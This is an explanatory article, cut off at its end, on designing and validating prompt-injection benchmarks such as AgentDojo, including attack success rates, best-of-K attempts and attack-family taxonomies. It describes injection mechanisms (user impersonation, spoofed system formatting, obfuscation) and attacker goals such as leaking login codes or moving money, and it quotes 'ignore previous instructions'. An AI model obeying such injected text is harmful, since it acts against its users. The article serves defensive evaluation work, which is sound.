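# Building and Validating a Red-Team Benchmark for One Vulnerability Class, with Prompt Injection as the Main Case

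## What a prompt-injection benchmark consists of

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, in which text supplied by an attacker makes the model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. The attack is possible because the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents it reads as one stretch of text, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. A chatbot may give an odd answer as a result, while an AI agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a mail client or a payment service, may pay a bill on the attacker's instructions.

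*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection direct when the user supplies the rogue instructions, and indirect when an adversary has planted them in outside content, such as a webpage or an email, that the model processes during a task. Research on agents has moved toward indirect injection, the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected up to October 2025 in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*.

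Jailbreaking is a different attack, and Wang and colleagues left papers about it out of their survey. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants content that the model's makers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection the user is the victim, and the action that the attacker wants can be perfectly ordinary: sending a colleague a link, say. An assistant ought to send links when its user asks. What is wrong is who asked. So a jailbreak test can look at an answer and ask whether it is harmful, while an injection test has to know what the user authorised. (Direct injection sits closer to jailbreaking, since there too the user attacks, but its target is the developer's instructions for one product rather than the model's general refusals. An attacker can also put a jailbreak inside an injected text.)

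*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether an instruction counts as an injection depends on what the user authorised. In its example, a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to an address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary, but is following a legitimate command if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions. A benchmark therefore has to specify what the user asked for, as well as the suspicious text.

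### The parts, as AgentDojo builds them

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that many later studies extend or borrow from. It simulates four settings where an agent might work: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank.

Each test case starts with a *user task*, the legitimate job the agent is given. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, all written by hand, and some need as many as 18 tool calls. One banking task, for example, asks the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a file. The test case also has an *attacker goal*, the specific action or disclosure that the injected text is meant to cause, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo has 27 attacker goals, labeled "injection tasks", ranging from sending a generic email to leaking a two-factor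 authentication code. A *scenario* is one user task paired with one attacker goal in one environment.

The attacker's text also needs an *injection point*, the place where it will appear. AgentDojo's environments contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly add text, such as the body of an email. AgentDojo also includes a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, so the software can put the attack where the agent will read it. Otherwise, an agent could pass by never opening the file that contains the attack. Placement also affects how often attacks succeed. With GPT-4o, the model that AgentDojo studies most closely, attacks at the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controls so much of what the tools return there. A badly chosen injection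 point can also spoil the user task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents this in the bill-paying case, where the injected text replaced the details that the agent needed to pay the bill.

The *attack text* is the wording that fills the placeholder, and a scenario with one attack text in it is a *probe*, the single item that a team runs and scores. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on GPT-4o with the attacker goals unchanged. Three short ones, including the well-known "ignore previous instructions", succeeded in roughly 4% to 6% of cases. The fourth, a polite message written as if from the user and asking the model to do the extra task first, succeeded in about 58%. In a separate comparison, addressing this message to the wrong model or signing it with the wrong user's name cut its success rate from about 46% to about 23%, so a team that copies the template without changing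 the names would make its model look much safer than it is.

The *harness* around the model consists of the system prompt, the tools, the simulated environment, any limit on the number of steps, and any defences. AgentDojo's system prompt casts the agent as the assistant of an employee at a fictional company. AgentDojo gives the number of tools as 70 in one place and 74 in another; its counts for the four environments add up to 74, possibly because some tools are used in more than one. In one AgentDojo experiment, GPT-4o had to choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and the rest were withheld. This defence reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% without changing the model, so a score always applies to the combination of model and harness.

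The benchmark must then determine whether the attack worked. AgentDojo's *success check* is a short program for each attacker goal, which can compare the environment before and after the run to see, for example, whether money was moved or an email was sent. A second program checks the user task in the same way. AgentDojo uses programs rather than a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The drawbacks are that someone has to write each check, and that a yes-or-no check can't record partial success. One travel goal asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also to email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the goal's success rate is 0%.

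The last part is *aggregation*, the rule that turns hundreds of yes-or-no results into a score. One rule counts every probe separately. Another counts a scenario as lost if any of several attack texts succeeds in it, which better reflects an attacker who can try again. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies the second rule to a selection from AgentDojo. It runs seven attack templates on each of 130 scenarios, for a total of 910 runs, and reports the score as a share of the 130 scenarios.

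### Three rates

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that the success check scores as successful. An attempt can be a probe or a whole scenario, depending on the aggregation rule. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. *Utility under attack* is the share it completes with an attack present. For this metric, AgentDojo counts a task only if the agent also avoids adversarial side effects.

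In AgentDojo's main results, GPT-4o had a benign utility of 69%, a utility under attack of 50% and an ASR of 48%. (The 58% above comes from the separate comparison of wordings.) On its own, the ASR can make a weak model look secure. Cohere's Command R+ had an ASR of about 1%, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that models with low utility often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection has redirected them. Utility under attack also captures attacks that stop the user's work without achieving the attacker's goal.

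### Why AgentDojo has both 629 and 949 cases

*AgentDojo* originally paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 cases. *Bad Memory* (2026) still uses that figure, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900. Both are right, for different versions of the benchmark. The original had 6 attacker goals for the workspace, while the Inspect Evals version, a port to the UK AI Safety Institute's testing framework, lists 14. Pairing the larger set of goals with the user tasks gives the higher figure. At least some of the added goals came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to its *AgentDojo-Inspect* record, its staff wrote new workspace goals about mass data exfiltration, which have since gone into the main version.

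| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Attacker goals, later | Cases, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

(Inspect Evals lists only 20 Slack tasks, so its own version of these four environments would come to 944.)

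Eight new goals in the workspace environment added 320 cases and raised the workspace's share of the benchmark from 38% to 59%. Such a shift can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model that falls to 10% of workspace attacks and 50% of all others would have an overall ASR of 35% on the old set and 26% on the new one. The new case mix may also contribute to a gap in reported results. For the same release of GPT-4o and nominally the same attack, Inspect Evals lists an ASR of 47.69% from the original leaderboard and 31.4% from its own port, while benign utility is almost identical at about 69%. But the port also runs its own agent code, so the case mix is only one possible cause.

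### Why a team builds its own test

Public benchmarks cover the tools, data and attackers that their designers had in mind. AgentDojo did not cover remote code execution, database exfiltration or automated phishing, so when the American institute's technical staff wanted to assess those risks, they spent several days repairing and extending it, according to NIST. AgentDojo also models only a single session, so it does not test injections that an agent saves to memory and obeys in a later session. *Bad Memory* compares these with ordinary injections, which act while the agent is reading the poisoned content. A company whose assistant keeps long-term notes about its users therefore cannot use a good AgentDojo score to rule out that risk.

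Attackers' goals also differ between applications, and the choice of goal can greatly change the result. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) uses AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with four new attacker goals, all of which involve leaking data that the agent encounters while working. The attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time when the injected text asked for personal details but no password. Requests for the password alone failed every time on every model but one, so a bank that tested only for password theft would have concluded that its assistant was nearly safe.

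Scores are also harder to interpret when the attacks are old. AgentDojo's attack texts have been public since 2024, and the polite message that succeeded in 48% of cases against GPT-4o succeeded in 7% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The lower rate may reflect real resistance to injection or just familiarity with one famous message, and the score alone doesn't show which. Chang and colleagues give some reason to suspect familiarity, since their targeted variants of 40 AgentDojo workspace cases produced successful attacks that the originals had not. AgentDojo's documentation lists testing with the default attacks alone as an unsuitable use of the benchmark. According to Inspect Evals, the American and British institutes have developed better attacks but have not published them.

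A team doesn't have to build any of this from scratch. Alizadeh and colleagues reused an existing environment and changed the goals, which is probably the cheapest sensible approach for a team whose product resembles one of the four settings. Running costs are seldom an obstacle. In 2024, running the full set of 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about 35 dollars.

### An invented example: the mailbox assistant

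Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that reads and answers email. Its team writes 10 user tasks, such as summarising the unread mail or finding the due date of an invoice. It also writes 5 attacker goals, such as forwarding a login code to an outside address or deleting a message from the user's lawyer. Pairing every task with every goal gives 10 × 5 = 50 scenarios. The team then picks 6 attack families, which are groups of attacks that rely on the same mechanism, however they are worded. It writes one text from each family for each scenario, which makes 50 × 6 = 300 probes. The team also runs each of the 10 user tasks once with no attack present to measure benign utility.

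If 30 of the 300 probes succeed against a model, the ASR counted by probe is 10%. The ASR can also be counted by scenario, with a scenario lost if any of its six probes succeeds. It is then 10% if the 30 successes fall in only 5 scenarios, and 60% if each falls in a different scenario.

Whichever figure the team reports, other people need evidence that it describes the model. Some of this evidence comes from checking whether the six families cover the attacks the company has reason to fear, whether the success check agrees with careful human readers, and whether control runs rule out broken cases. Tests with attackers who adapt to the model show how much the figure rises, and item statistics show whether a gap between two models exceeds the noise. Comparisons with other tests, public competitions and attacks on deployed products show whether the figure holds outside the team's own 300 probes.

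## What an attack success rate estimates, and when two rates can be compared

The mailbox team's 10% describes 300 runs, 30 of which ended in a successful attack. But the team wants to know how well its assistant will resist emails that nobody has written yet, while working for users who phrase their requests differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) work out when an ASR can support such a claim. They draw on statistics and on the measurement theory that social scientists use for concepts that can't be measured directly, such as how democratic a country is.

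Their opening example is medical. In an imagined trial, 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the drug cares about a different quantity, the survival rate among all the patients who might take it, and nobody has observed that. Statisticians call the unknown quantity the *estimand* and the figure from the trial an *estimate* of it. An ASR is an estimate in the same sense, and its estimand is a probability: the chance that a certain kind of attack on a certain system reaches its goal. (Whether the drug is *better* is a further question, since it might have terrible side effects. A lower ASR doesn't settle which model is safer either, as with Command R+ in AgentDojo.)

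### From a worry to a number

A threat model, in computer security, is a statement of what an attacker wants, controls, knows and may spend. Chouldechova and colleagues turn it into a definition of the estimand. Their *probabilistic threat model* has three components, M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion, a rule that gives 1 if the system's response counts as the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.
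- D is the distribution of attacker goals: which goals there are, and how much weight each one carries.
- C is the set of conditions, meaning the constraints, resources and information under which the attack takes place.

A change in any of these changes the estimand, even if the model stays exactly the same.

The threat model comes between a vague concern and a working test. The mailbox company starts with the concern that outsiders might take over its assistant by email. Its team turns this concern into a definition by writing down s, D and C, a step the paper calls systematization. In the next step, operationalization, the team builds a test to match the definition, using 50 scenarios to stand in for D and a program that inspects the simulated mailbox to stand in for s. The team then runs the test, a step called execution, to produce the number.

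Errors can enter at every step. A definition can miss the concern altogether. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which a program could detect perfectly. A test can also fail to measure what a good definition describes, for example if the team's program looks for new emails but overlooks forwarded ones. In Chouldechova and colleagues' reading of the jailbreak literature, researchers often skip the definition and go straight from a word like "safety" to a list of prompts, a judge and a table of ASRs.

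### Two requirements for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues name two requirements that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that comparing the estimands must make sense for the claim in question. For example, if one drug's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that does not show the first drug is better, and enrolling more patients would not help.

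Injection testing is open to the same mistake. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% and 63%. All three figures come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, and they don't contradict each other. The 0.5% is the share of all attempts in a public competition that succeeded, counting failed first drafts as attempts. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply to the user. The 4.7% is the success rate of a single strong attack, and the 63% is the rate when the attacker has 100 tries. A buyer who compared the 0.5% with a rival model's rate over 100 tries would learn almost nothing about either model.

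The other requirement, *measurement validity*, is that each number measures its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Each prompt was meant to violate a provider's usage policy. They judged that answering the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven, and not in two. A high ASR on those ten prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety. Validity also fails if the judge tends to miss real successes in one model's answers and report false ones in another's, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both.

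Comparing two models on the same test can be invalid if one developer trained its model on the benchmark's cases, because the test then measures something different for that model than for the other. Valid comparisons can also use different tests. For example, a mailbox assistant for Canada needs attack texts in English and in French, and both sets can use the same definition of a successful attack.

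### What changes for prompt injection

Chouldechova and colleagues use jailbreaking as their main example, although they expect the argument to apply to red teaming more widely. In a jailbreak, the attacker's goal is a harmful request, so D is a distribution over requests. The attacker's goal in an injection means little without the user's task and the point where the injection enters it, so D has to be a distribution over whole scenarios.

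Benchmark builders often set that distribution without meaning to. Under AgentDojo's all-pairs design, each goal's weight depends on how many user tasks share its environment. Adding eight workspace goals later changed D, so an "AgentDojo ASR" from 2024 and one from the larger set estimate different things. Comparisons between goals are also risky. Chouldechova and colleagues compare rating a model across risk areas to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If the mailbox assistant deletes messages for attackers more often than it forwards login codes, the team may just have written better attacks for deletion.

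The success criterion s must also take in the agent's tool calls and what the user authorised, in addition to the request and the response.

The list of conditions grows the most. It includes which text the attacker controls, what the attacker can see, and the whole harness, including its tools and defences. It also includes exposure, meaning whether the agent reaches the injected text at all. Exposure has no real counterpart in jailbreaking, where the model always receives the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varied depth, the number of tool calls an agent had to make before it reached the injected text. With each step deeper, the agent finished its task before reaching the text in roughly three or four more of the 20 scenarios. A low ASR at great depth therefore partly reflects how short the tasks are.

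The source of the attack texts is another condition, and it is easy to leave out. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs and replayed each from the injection point with text from Shade, its automated attacker. Shade had trained against Claude models, and the report advises caution in comparing models on the results. Shade may be better at finding weaknesses in Claude than in other models, which would make the others look more resistant than they are. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), MLCommons, an industry consortium, avoids this problem by refusing to test any model that was used to create or tune the attacks. A small team may not be able to do that, but it can at least record which model its attack writers developed their attacks on.

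Chang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering coverage. They argue that defences cannot be compared fairly using an ASR over an underspecified mix of attack properties, and that users cannot tell from it whether the benchmark covers their own threat model.

### Counting repeated attempts

In jailbreak studies, "attack success rate" more often means the share of goals the attacker reached than the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal usually counts as reached if any one of several tries worked, so the rate depends heavily on the number of tries.

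If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 0.98. So a model that gives way once in a hundred attempts will show a 98% attack success rate if the evaluator makes 392 attempts and counts any success among them.

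The 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings on Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open model, and took 8 responses at each, for 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. Their ASR was 0.89. They compared this with GCG, an attack that uses 500 optimisation steps to build a string of odd characters to append to the prompt. For GCG they generated one response per prompt and got an ASR of 0.31. They concluded that their method was more effective, but 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would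 score GCG on the best of 392 of the strings it built along the way.

They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at each setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 almost regardless of the setting, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words), while the best-of-49 rate climbed steadily with temperature. Most of the attack's apparent power came from drawing many varied responses and keeping the best.

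This led them to ask how well an attacker would do with no technique. They sent the 160 prompts mentioned above, unmodified, to a Llama 2 chat model at temperature 2.0 and drew 50 responses to each. (The main text names the 7B version of the model, an appendix the 13B one.) For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged a success. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also dispute whether these prompts are harmful, so the 83% should not be taken as a measure of danger. It is still a high enough baseline to weaken a best-of-50 figure as evidence of a clever attack.

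The result does not seem to depend on the unusually high temperature of 2.0. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found much the same at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. With a single response to each of 50 unmodified requests, Llama 2 7B produced no successes. With 100 responses to each, it produced at least one success for 50% of the requests according to a model-based judge, and for about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

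Changing the attempt budget can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna, another small open model. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a layered science-fiction story. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 responses and the story only one. When each could draw at most five, the story led by 66% to 16%. Rewriting was also cut from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, changed only the number of attempts and found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was behind at one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

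A best-of-K rate is still legitimate, because attackers do try again. For an attacker with 392 tries, the best-of-392 rate is the right estimand. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that reporting only the strongest version of an attack reflects the attacker's best case, which is one valid threat model among several, and that a defender who patches against that version may miss prompts on which other versions succeed.

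For injection, the sensible K depends on the product. A jailbreaker can retry with almost no effort, but someone who attacks through email needs the assistant to open another message each time and may never find out whether the last one worked.

### Two models that both score 10%

The formula assumes a single p, but p can vary across a benchmark's scenarios. Suppose the mailbox team tests two models. Model A yields with probability 10% in each of the 50 scenarios, while Model B always yields in 5 of them and never in the other 45. With one attempt per scenario, both have an expected ASR of 10%. With ten attempts per scenario, the expected share of scenarios in which A yields at least once rises to 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%. B's share stays at 10% because the extra attempts succeed only in the same five scenarios.

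Other ways of counting give other answers:

| What the team counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in each scenario | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 65% | 10% |
| Success in all ten attempts | practically 0% | 10% |
| One attempt in the weakest scenario | 10% | 100% |

Researchers use rules like the all-ten rule to find attacks that work reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires repeated success before it counts a jailbreak, and notes that the ASR can fall sharply as the required number of successes rises from one to ten. The last row describes an attacker who knows the model's weaknesses and targets them. So A does worse against a persistent attacker who doesn't know its weaknesses, and B does worse against an attacker who does.

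A and B are also the two extremes of how much an attacker can gain from repeated attempts. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p rises. At K = 10, raising p from 0 to 10% adds 65 percentage points, while raising it from 10% to 100% adds only 35. For a given one-attempt ASR, the attacker therefore gains most from repetition when p is the same in every scenario, and gains nothing when p is either 0 or 100% in each one. If attempts are independent, a one-attempt ASR of 10% is compatible with any ten-attempt ASR from 10% to 65%.

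Real models fall in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), reports tests of five attacker goals on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every case had carried the same 57% risk, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them. For Opus 4.5, the same 4.7% risk in every scenario would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but The Decoder's figures are 33.6% and 63%. The model behaves rather like A for the first ten attempts and then much less so, presumably because the attack almost never works in the remaining scenarios. Attempts too similar to count as independent would also hold the rate down. In the experiment on injection depth, the attack never succeeded at any of the five depths in 5 of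 the 20 scenarios. Most of these called for destructive or highly privileged actions, such as deleting files.

In the Llama 2 experiments, raising the temperature moved the model from B towards A. The chance of success fell for many prompts that had been easy, and rose slightly above zero for many that had been safe. The average success rate barely changed, but the best-of-49 rate rose sharply.

A team that can't run a thousand attempts per scenario can try to predict the result from fewer. Feng and colleagues assumed that the success probability varies between prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where a small α means that many prompts have success probabilities near zero. If all prompts shared one p, the share would shrink much faster,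 exponentially. They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

For Opus 4.5, the unbroken share shrank by a factor of 0.56 between ten attempts and a hundred, from 66.4% to 37%. If it shrank by the same factor again, 21% would remain unbroken at a thousand attempts, for an ASR of about 79%. This is an extrapolation, and the shape of the curve is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N success does not follow a clean power law, and models the spread between prompts with a different distribution. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values belong to one set of prompts and one combination of attacker, model and judge. Such a prediction can help in deciding whether a larger run is worth the money, but it is a poor substitute for doing the run.

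Telling A from B takes comparatively little work. The team only has to keep the results for each scenario and run all 50 a second time. Attacks on B succeed in the same five scenarios as before, while attacks on A succeed in about five that are mostly new.

### A threat model for the mailbox assistant

Dziemian and colleagues' description of their attacker is a good pattern to copy. Their attacker controls a fixed portion of one outside source, sees the whole conversation so far, knows the exact tool call to aim for, and gets a single turn of the agent's work. The mailbox team's version might read as follows.

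> The attacker is an outsider who knows the user's email address and can send ordinary emails. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the tools, the user's request or anyone else's messages, and cannot see the mailbox or the assistant's replies. The attacker knows which tools the assistant has from the product's public description. The attacker wants one of five things, such as having a login code sent to an outside address. An attempt succeeds if the assistant carries out that action in the simulated mailbox and the user did not ask for it. Proposing the action does not count. The attacker may send up to ten emails per scenario, each using a prewritten text, chosen at random, from one of the six attack families. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the mailbox, and the assistant always opens the email. All 50 scenarios carry equal weight. The assistant uses the release version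 of the model, with the product's own system prompt, tools and settings, and stops after 20 steps.

The estimand is therefore the probability that at least one of ten such emails achieves its goal in a randomly drawn scenario. Some of the lines are debatable, which is a good reason to write them down. The team weights the goals equally for convenience, because it doesn't know how often real attackers would go after login codes. Assuming that the assistant always opens the email makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. Dziemian and colleagues make similar assumptions, and describe their results as an upper bound on what a single-turn attacker can do, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. The mailbox figure isn't an upper bound, because its attacker writes all the emails beforehand, and one who could revise them after each failure might do much better.

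Anyone who publishes the resulting ASR should state, with the number:

- the success criterion, and the program, model or person that applied it;
- whether the denominator is attempts, probes or scenarios;
- the number of attempts per scenario, when they stop, and how they combine into one result;
- the scenarios and their weights;
- the source of the attack texts, and any model the authors developed them against;
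- the exact model version, its settings and the harness, including defences;
- the one-attempt rate beside the full-budget rate, with results for each attacker goal and some measure of their uncertainty.

Nguyen and colleagues give much of the same reporting advice, and add that a team should run the unmodified request with the same number of attempts as the attack. For prompt injection, the nearest equivalent to the unmodified request is the attacker's instruction placed in the email without persuasive wording.

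Model settings can change an ASR substantially. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its ASR in long conversations by more than 40 percentage points. Developers have not always supplied such details. According to VentureBeat, the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 has injection scores but no breakdown by type of agent and no figures for repeated attempts.

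Missing details are hard to recover later. MLCommons could not reproduce some of the published jailbreak rates it tried, and notes that studies differ in what they count as success. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recompute the rates. The mailbox team should save every attempt with its scenario, attack text, settings, transcript and verdict, so someone with a different threat model can calculate a different ASR from the same runs.

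## Choosing attack families and writing probes: evidence of coverage

In the mailbox assistant's threat model, the attacker draws a prewritten text at random from one of six attack families, but the threat model doesn't specify the families. If all six are variations on one trick, the team's 300 probes will test only one weakness.

### What published taxonomies sort by

Benchmark builders have no agreed list of attack families to copy. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, extracted 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for injections and jailbreaks. Only 779 of these describe how an attack text is built. The other 709 describe things such as the channel the text arrives through, the attacker's goal or the method used to find the attack.

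The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts attacks by how someone produced the text. Of its 37 attack papers, 23 rely on rules of thumb, mostly human-written templates, and 14 use an algorithm that searches for wording that works. This division reveals a weakness in current testing, since benchmarks and defence papers still rely mainly on templates. But the mailbox team can't use it to define attack families, because it groups together templates that have nothing in common except a human author.

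Chang and colleagues describe each attack by nine yes-or-no properties. They ask whether the text:

- comes from a source the system trusts;
- is split across several inputs;
- is hidden from the user;
- needs decoding before a person can read it;
- waits for some condition before it takes effect;
- tries to change what the agent remembers;
- concerns the same topic as the user's task;
- adds or removes actions, or only alters the content of authorised ones;
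- leaves the user's task intact.

The list includes only properties that change what a defence would have to observe or do. The nine properties are therefore a good checklist for whole test cases, but most of them do little to explain why a model complies with an attack.

Damianakis and Psounis's own taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by mechanism, which is what defines an attack family. They hold the attacker's request fixed, ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply, and identify six mechanisms. They then used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The table gives the share of templates that use each mechanism and shows AgentDojo's 36 templates separately. A template can use several mechanisms.

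| Family | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | AgentDojo | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The order itself: its phrasing, its emphasis, or how it attaches to the user's task | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source: formatting that imitates the system's own messages | 35% | 94% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Legibility: the text is encoded, translated, broken up or buried in noise | 5% | 8% | 69% |
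| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as claimed authority or urgency | 29% | 89% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation: a role, game or fiction in which the order seems to belong | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, fixed so that it leaves no room to decline | 8% | 0% | 12% |

A low score on AgentDojo's templates is therefore not evidence of how a system handles scenario framing or output coercion. The competition column is harder to interpret because it describes what people tried, and only about 2% of the distinct entries in LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their goal. The 69% for obfuscation may also be specific to defended systems, since hiding the text is an obvious way to try to get past a filter.

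Damianakis and Psounis call the choice of six attack families a heuristic approximation and give conditions for adding or merging families. None of the 1,488 published categories required a seventh family, which is encouraging, although the same people drew up the families and did the matching. The labels seem reliable, since the first author labelled 300 templates without seeing the language model's answers and the two sets of labels agreed closely (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Labelling by someone who had not designed the taxonomy would have been a stricter test.

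### From the threat model to a grid

The mailbox team can now lay out a grid of entry points, attacker goals and attack families. An outsider who can only send ordinary emails controls three entry points: the subject line, the body and any attachment. The threat model already lists five attacker goals, and PIAtlas supplies six attack families, so the grid has 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 cells.

The 300 probes are enough to fill it. Each goal has ten scenarios, one for each user task. The team could put the injected text in the body in five scenarios, an attachment in three and the subject line in two. Each scenario gets one text from each family, so every cell holds five, three or two probes. Some cells may be impossible to fill, since a long forged conversation won't fit in a subject line. The team should mark them as such, so that readers don't think it forgot them.

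Nearly every injection contains an order of some kind, so the grid should define the first family more narrowly, as attacks that use only an order. The grid also needs a place for attacks that combine mechanisms, since only 38% of the benchmark templates use a single mechanism and most of the rest use two or three. A sensible plan is to write mostly single-mechanism examples, which show what a model is weak to, and add a few of the common pairs, such as a forged format combined with a claim of authority.

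Three lists don't capture everything that can vary. Chang and colleagues use nine properties with two values each, which allow 2^9 = 512 combinations. That is too many for a small benchmark to cover, so they check pairs of properties instead. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations to test. Together, the nine benchmarks they examined leave 19 of these untested. Of those 19, 15 are among the 36 combinations in which both properties take their less common value.

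Covering every pair is easy. A single probe covers 36 of the 144 combinations, and a standard result in the design of experiments implies that six well-chosen probes could cover them all if every combination were feasible. Six probes are too few to measure a success rate. The check is useful for finding what a team has overlooked, though some gaps take a lot of work to fill. Testing whether an attack alters the agent's memory, for example, requires an agent with a memory.

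The cells also need weights. If cell c has weight w_c, and s_c of its n_c probes succeed, the overall ASR is

Σ w_c × (s_c / n_c), with the weights adding up to 1.

The weights come from the threat model, and the number of probes in a cell only affects how precisely the team measures that cell. A team can therefore write extra probes for a rare family without making that family dominate the score. Damianakis and Psounis recommend this kind of oversampling for obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion.

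The choice of weights can change the score a lot. Suppose 30% of obfuscated attacks and 5% of all others succeed against a model. If obfuscated attacks carry 5% of the weight, as in the benchmark templates, the ASR is about 6%. If they carry 69%, as in the competition, it is about 22%. Real incidents suggest that the lower weight is more realistic. Obfuscation appeared in one of the thirteen publicly disclosed attacks that Damianakis and Psounis examined, or two if documented variants count. However, thirteen attacks, mostly on systems connected to tools, are too few to establish the right weight.

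With evidence this thin, the equal weights in the team's threat model are defensible. They are still a choice about entry points, because they give the email body half the total weight. Publishing the result for every family lets readers with better information apply different weights.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what a tool returns

The grid does not yet cover user tasks, and Wang and colleagues find that existing benchmarks have limited coverage of them too. Most benchmark tasks are fully specified by the user, such as finding a date or sending a message, so an agent can do them while ignoring every instruction-like sentence in the material it reads. Real users also assign tasks in which the agent is supposed to choose its next step based on the material, for example by following a configuration file or by taking one of two branches depending on what it finds. The survey calls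 these *context-dependent tasks*.

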